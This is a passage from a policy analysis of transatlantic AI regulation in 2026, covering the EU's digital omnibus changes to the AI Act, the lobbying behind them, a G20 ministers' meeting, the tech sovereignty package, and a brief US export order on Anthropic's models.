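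Her argument is in tension with Vance's. He said that European rules crush small firms and protect incumbents, while she says that they weigh on the American giants. Both can be right, because American companies could pay most of the total bill while a European startup paid far more for its size. If the paperwork for a model cost €2 million, for example, that would be 0.002 per cent of turnover for a company taking in €100 billion and 2 per cent for one taking in €100 million. Vance's point about small firms therefore doesn't support Meta's complaint.

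On the evidence so far, the Commission has the stronger argument about discrimination. It has said less about the other complaint in Trump's memorandum. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still cost more than it is worth, so denying discrimination does not answer that complaint. To support the complaint, though, a critic would have to compare the cost of complying with the harm the rules prevent, and Nagrath estimates neither.

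### The G20 meeting of September 2026

By April 2026 the Commission was discussing with Washington how to set up a dialogue on digital technologies and markets, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. The two sides still disagreed on 1 September, when the United States hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

Kratsios, who was co-hosting, asked G20 members to adopt the "Carolina Principles", which commit governments to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" and so to rely on existing law where they can. A White House official said the US would also press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Geo News, *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, calls this approach "procedural rather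 than substantive", because Washington was asking countries not to create institutions that could write rules, rather than proposing better rules.

The EU already had such an institution in the AI Office, and the principles did not require it to close that office. According to Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, Kratsios said that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators. The G20 also can't compel its members. This request was much milder than Trump's the year before.

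Elon Musk told the meeting more bluntly that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal", and that this slows progress. The first claim is not true of the AI Act's rules for models. A provider has duties to meet, but it doesn't need a licence from the Commission to release a general-purpose model.

Virkkunen played down the difference. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she said, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. She argued that Europe regulates in advance, while America often arrives at similar protections through court cases and state laws.

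The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026) tests Virkkunen's claim against a settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 with 51 American attorneys general. Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight, to limit them to two hours a day, and to pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The payment is roughly fifty times Meta's 2025 DMA fine, which makes it harder to argue that Europe is uniquely tough on American companies. But the case was about social media and bound one company after the alleged harm, whereas the AI Act binds every provider beforehand, so Kratsios could accept all of Virkkunen's examples and still prefer to let companies try things first.

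She had better evidence in how governments test new models. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which may give officials access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the government had reviewed his company's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it." Virkkunen said the EU was working on its own plans for testing before release. Here the two governments are looking at the same companies' models for similar reasons. But anyone can read the AI Act, and a company can challenge a fine in court, while the White House does not plan to publish its framework.

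The ministers closed the meeting on 2 September with a statement warning against overly strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. Brussels could easily accept this wording because the Commission doesn't regard its own rules as too strict, and Virkkunen was already promising to make Europe "easier, simpler, faster" for business.

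## Is the EU giving in to American firms or shutting them out?

In 2026 the Commission faced two criticisms that seem to contradict each other. European campaigners said it was using the digital omnibus to weaken its digital laws and please American companies, while other critics said it was planning to shut those companies out through a package of proposals on tech sovereignty. Viola was promoting both the omnibus and the package.

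### What the omnibus changes in the AI Act

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, in two parts. One amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. The think tank Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) sets out the main changes that the Commission wanted to make to the AI Act:

- The rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, would wait until technical standards were ready, or until August 2028 at the latest.
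- Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understood AI. The Commission and national governments would encourage training instead.
- Companies that judged their own system exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to enter it in an EU database.
- Companies could use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to look for bias in any AI system or model, and not only in high-risk systems.
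- "Small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), would get some of the privileges of SMEs, such as simpler documentation and lighter fines.

None of this would relax the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Meta and Google had been arguing about those duties in 2025.

### The lobbying papers

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the proposal with papers that technology companies and their trade associations had sent to the Commission and national governments. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) found close matches on three of the changes to the AI Act. It also put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023.

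Their analysis dates from January, when the text was still a proposal. The Parliament and the member states then rewrote parts of it, so we can now compare the industry's requests with the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | No registration (DigitalEurope, Dot Europe) | No registration | Registration stays, with less information to file |
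| Start of the high-risk rules | At least 12 months after standards are ready (DigitalEurope) | When standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those built into products |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allowed for all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Allowed for all where "necessary" | Allowed for all where "strictly necessary" |
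| The AI Act as a whole | A pause in implementation and enforcement (Meta) | No general pause | No general pause |

The delay is the industry's biggest success in the table, but it is weak evidence of American influence. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for one. The law also had a problem, because it required companies to meet standards that were late and still unfinished.

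The plan to drop a registration requirement is better evidence for the campaigners. The AI Act lets a company decide for itself that its software poses no significant risk, for example because a recruitment tool only reformats CVs. Companies that used this exemption were meant to be listed in a public database. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission estimated that removing this requirement would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. That is too little for a large company to lobby over, so the attraction was presumably less scrutiny. The Commission did not estimate what the change would cost the authorities that enforce the law.

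The third match is more mixed. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority, a company needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. Google asked for permission to use such data across all AI systems, and it got most of what it wanted. The article in the AI Act lets a company use the data only to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. This is narrower than what the campaigners warned of, which was that companies would gather sensitive data to train AI. The Commission had deliberately lowered the test from strict necessity to plain necessity, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, but the Parliament and the member states restored the stricter wording.

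The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. In *Omnibus agreement*, the law firm Linklaters considered the original simplifications modest and thought the negotiations had watered them down further.

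The legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The law expands the powers of the AI Office, mostly over large companies. The Office now supervises many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, as well as AI built into the very large platforms and search engines, such as Meta's assistant inside Instagram. A large company may well prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones, but the law gives that regulator powers of inspection and fines, so the change does not look like giving in to American firms.

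The campaigners have a stronger case on the other half of the omnibus, which is not yet law. The Commission proposed to treat AI development as a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, so that companies could train models on personal data without asking for consent, though people could still opt out. Almost every technology company and trade association had lobbied on this point, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, and Meta and Google hold enormous amounts of personal data. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* predicts that negotiations will probably run well into 2027.

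### Does softening the rules invite more pressure?

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, objects to the strategy behind the omnibus. On 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission published the proposals, EU representatives presented them to their American counterparts. Howard Lutnick responded by offering lower steel tariffs if the EU also weakened its platform laws. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* concludes that the Trump administration responds to partial concessions by pressing for more. ECFR argues that by promising to simplify its rules, the Commission accepted the American claim that regulation is why Europe lags in innovation. ECFR instead blames barriers inside the EU market and the flow of European savings and skills to the United States.

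Lutnick's response is good evidence that the omnibus did not ease American pressure on the EU. It is much weaker evidence that the omnibus encouraged more pressure, because Trump had already threatened tariffs over the same platform laws in August, before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Washington might have pressed just as hard if the Commission had proposed nothing.

The idea of simplifying the rules also had European origins. ECFR itself traces it to complaints from European business and to Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness, which came out in September 2024, before Trump won re-election. American pressure may have affected the details or the timing, but it doesn't explain why the Commission wanted to simplify in the first place.

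ECFR's more practical advice is to combine simpler rules with firmer enforcement. Whether the Commission does this would be a fair test of its intentions, and the work falls largely to Viola's department.

### Viola's case for the omnibus

Viola defended the changes in an interview with *The Parliament* magazine, published on 7 May 2026 as Puggioni's *Q&A* (2026). He said the Commission had spent the past year talking to European companies, and that anything that shortened the time to market was a "make it or break it" opportunity in AI. He said it was "crucial" to make wider use of real-world testing and of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The omnibus extends both to AI that will be built into products.

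He also said that the changes could save businesses €5 billion by 2029, and that this mattered most to SMEs and small mid-caps, which bear a disproportionate share of the burden. But the Jacques Delors Centre points out that the Commission's estimate leaves out the costs of adapting to new rules. The estimate also covers the whole omnibus, including the half still under negotiation. And it includes savings of €222.75 million a year from dropping the duty to train staff, which the legislators softened but kept.

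Viola said that companies worried less about the cost of rules than about authorities interpreting them differently. If he is right, whether the omnibus makes the rules clearer is a better measure of its success than how much paperwork it saves. The Jacques Delors Centre says several of the proposed changes to data law could make the rules less clear.

Viola is right that smaller companies gain something, since only they get simpler documentation, lower fines and priority access to the AI Office's sandbox. But the delay applies to everyone, so Microsoft gets the same extra 16 months to comply as a start-up that sells recruitment software.

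It is hard to say whether start-ups or large companies gain more from the reprieve. Compliance costs start-ups more relative to their size, so a reprieve is worth more to them. But a start-up that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 has lost its head start. The Jacques Delors Centre adds that large companies have more lawyers to exploit any loophole or ambiguity. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents the kind of company Viola said he was helping, warned the Commission against "creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents".

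Viola's reply doesn't answer the objection that large American companies benefit too. In the interview, he could have made the better argument that the omnibus leaves the duties of model providers in place and gives the AI Office more power over the largest companies.

Puggioni also asked about the Commission's "shift toward deregulation", and whether the end of the Trump era might reverse it. Viola replied that the partnership with the United States was "fundamental", then talked about competitiveness and investment. He neither confirmed nor denied that Washington had influenced the omnibus. But he said a digital sovereignty package was coming soon.

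### The tech sovereignty package

The Commission presented that package on 3 June 2026 as its answer to Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing (computing power and storage rented over the internet), Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

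The package has two main laws, one on semiconductors and one called the Cloud and AI Development Act. The second aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. The lowest level requires little more than keeping data in the EU, while the highest requires full European ownership and control, according to *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab.

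The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* that the law would steer sensitive public-sector work away from American suppliers. Europe could then lose access to the best AI in the areas where quality matters most.

However, Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the other 90 per cent. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package that ICLE describes as a wall "very feeble" and said the Commission had watered it down under pressure from Washington.

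A requirement of full European ownership would exclude American companies, and for the most sensitive contracts the exclusion is deliberate. Supporters argue that American law can compel an American company to hand over its customers' data even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. Opponents reply that ownership rules raise costs and that European suppliers can't yet offer services on the same scale as American ones.

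### The order of 12 June

Nine days after the Commission presented the package, the US government gave the package's supporters a much better argument than any of their own. The Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter, signed by Lutnick, about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or give any foreign person access to them. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

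A day later the company suspended both models for everyone, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The German broadcaster DW reports that Washington was worried about jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that rival models had them too. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

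The Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported on 15 June. Trump had been making the same complaint about Europe's digital rules. Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

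On 26 June the US government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5. It lifted the order altogether on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. The interruption had lasted less than three weeks, but Europeans had learned that a US order could cut off access to the models.

### Viola in Washington

Viola spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 24 June, while the order was still in force. The organisers had asked him to explain the EU's sovereignty agenda and where the EU and the US could cooperate or might diverge, according to the Atlantic Council's *Roberto Viola on the EU's tech sovereignty agenda and US-EU cooperation* (2026).

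Viola presented tech sovereignty as a bid for trusted cooperation with the United States, not a break with American technology, as Dinzeo (2026) reported in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*. But he also warned his hosts that if Washington restricted access to the most advanced AI models, Europe might move from mutual reliance towards a more defensive position, because people would fear that a critical technology could be "switched on and off" from outside the EU.

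This is Viola's most direct recorded comment on a decision by the Trump administration. It also suited an American audience because it appealed to their interests. The US government wants the world to buy American AI, but cutting customers off without notice gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, had made much the same point to Nolan the week before.

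The EU had also supported the friendly half of his message by joining Pax Silica the day before he spoke. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance that aims to secure supply chains for AI and reduce dependence on China. The Italian journalist Federica Meta (2026) reports in *Sovranità tecnologica, Virkkunen* that Henna Virkkunen made a similar case at a conference the day after his talk, saying that the aim was strategic independence and not isolationism.

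Viola said that American restrictions might make Europe defensive in future, but the package was already partly defensive. When Ursula von der Leyen presented it on 3 June, she said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals running. At a DFRLab workshop on digital sovereignty that same month, officials, companies and academics from both sides of the Atlantic considered protection against outside coercion the most concrete of the package's aims.

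The participants disagreed about how likely a cut-off was. Some pointed out that individual countries had lost access to SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments, without global finance collapsing. That is less reassuring for people living in those countries. The Anthropic order showed that a cut-off could hit allies as well as adversaries.

But the order also exposes a weakness in the Commission's plan. A hospital that used Fable 5 on computing power rented from a wholly European cloud company would have lost the model on 13 June like everyone else, because the order restricted the model and who could use it, regardless of who owned the cloud. Stricter ownership rules would protect the hospital's data and servers from American orders, but to keep its access to AI, it would need a good European model or one it had already downloaded and could run itself.

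Judging by the proposal, Viola was right that the EU is not breaking with American technology. Most contracts would stay open, and Europe couldn't quickly replace its American suppliers. He was less convincing if he meant that sovereignty excludes nobody, since the top level of assurance exists to keep some foreign suppliers out.

### A new law after "no new regulation"

The Cloud and AI Development Act is also hard to reconcile with Viola's earlier pledge of no new regulation. It would create a new system of assurance levels that public buyers and their suppliers would have to learn, whereas the Digital Networks Act merges existing rules.

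Viola could reply that the new law is industrial policy rather than regulation. It is largely about building data centres and deciding what governments buy, and it wouldn't add to the AI Act's duties for model developers. That would fit his 2024 remark that Europe needed no additional AI regulation. An American cloud company that lost a government contract because of its ownership would probably still consider the law regulation.
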